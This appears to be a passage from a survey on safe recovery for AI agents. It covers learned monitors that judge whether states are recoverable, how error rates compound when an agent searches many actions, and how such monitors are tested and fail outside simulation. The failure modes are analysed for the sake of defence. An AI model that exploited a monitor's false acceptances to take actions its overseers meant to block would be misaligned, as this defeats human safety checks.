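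ReGuard learns to survive, so its training doesn't direct it to a named safe region. Later work covers other parts of recovery. When a rule blocks an agent from using a software tool, *LEANGUARD* (2026) looks for a revised request that keeps the user's intention, then proves that the revision follows the rules. *Self-ReSET* (2026) stores the points at which a model's reasoning became unsafe and trains the model to continue safely from them.

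In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) study how an agent can recover after it has caused harm. They asked people what makes a good recovery and trained a model to rank possible plans accordingly. In a benchmark of 50 computer tasks, human judges rated the resulting recoveries higher than those of agents without the ranking. The work covers failures that an agent can repair, whereas the recovery rule usually treats failure as final.

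### When a doomed state looks recoverable

A method that wrongly rejects a safe state takes away some of the agent's freedom, while one that accepts an unrecoverable state may let the agent go there and fail. Accepting an unrecoverable state also leads to errors about other states, as happens when a region is wrongly listed as safe.

Choosing among many actions makes the problem worse. Suppose ten actions all lead to doomed states, and the network has an independent 5% chance of accepting each one. There is about a 40% chance that it accepts at least one, and an agent searching for an accepted action will find it and take it. ReGuard's monitor had a much higher error rate in the driving test, approving 44% of the actions from which its own recovery policy could not save the car.

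Designers can require a higher score before accepting a state, but this does not always help. When Wang and Zhang raised their threshold from 0.5% to 20% in a drone task, costs and rewards both fell substantially. At 30%, costs rose again. A higher threshold also cannot remove confident mistakes, such as the one with the sledge, whose discounted value keeps growing with its distance from the edge.

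Wang and Zhang also correct the network's scores at each layer using runs held out from training. Average costs rose without this correction. But the correction is a single number per layer, so the scores can be right on average but badly wrong for some states.

Tests on new data can put an upper limit on a method's error rate. If a method correctly rejects all of 300 randomly chosen doomed states, its true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. To establish a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, it would have to reject about 30,000 without a mistake. At the 0.42% error rate that Wang and Zhang measured, an agent that had to reject 100 doomed moves would still have about a 34% chance of accepting at least one, if the errors were independent.

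These limits apply only if the test states resemble those the agent will meet. An agent trying to earn more reward often moves close to the boundary, where mistakes are most likely, and a better controller may reach states that the records do not cover. For the humanoid robot, the method's error rate was 6.5% or less in simulation but 20% or more on the real robot, so a designer who tested only in simulation would have underestimated it.

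The tester also needs to know which states are really doomed. A grid can provide the answer for a simple simulated car, but not for a humanoid. If a recorded run reaches a certified safe region without failing, every state along it was recoverable. A run that stops before any failure, whether recorded or simulated, does not show whether its states were recoverable. A fall does not prove that the states before it were doomed, because a better controller might have avoided it.
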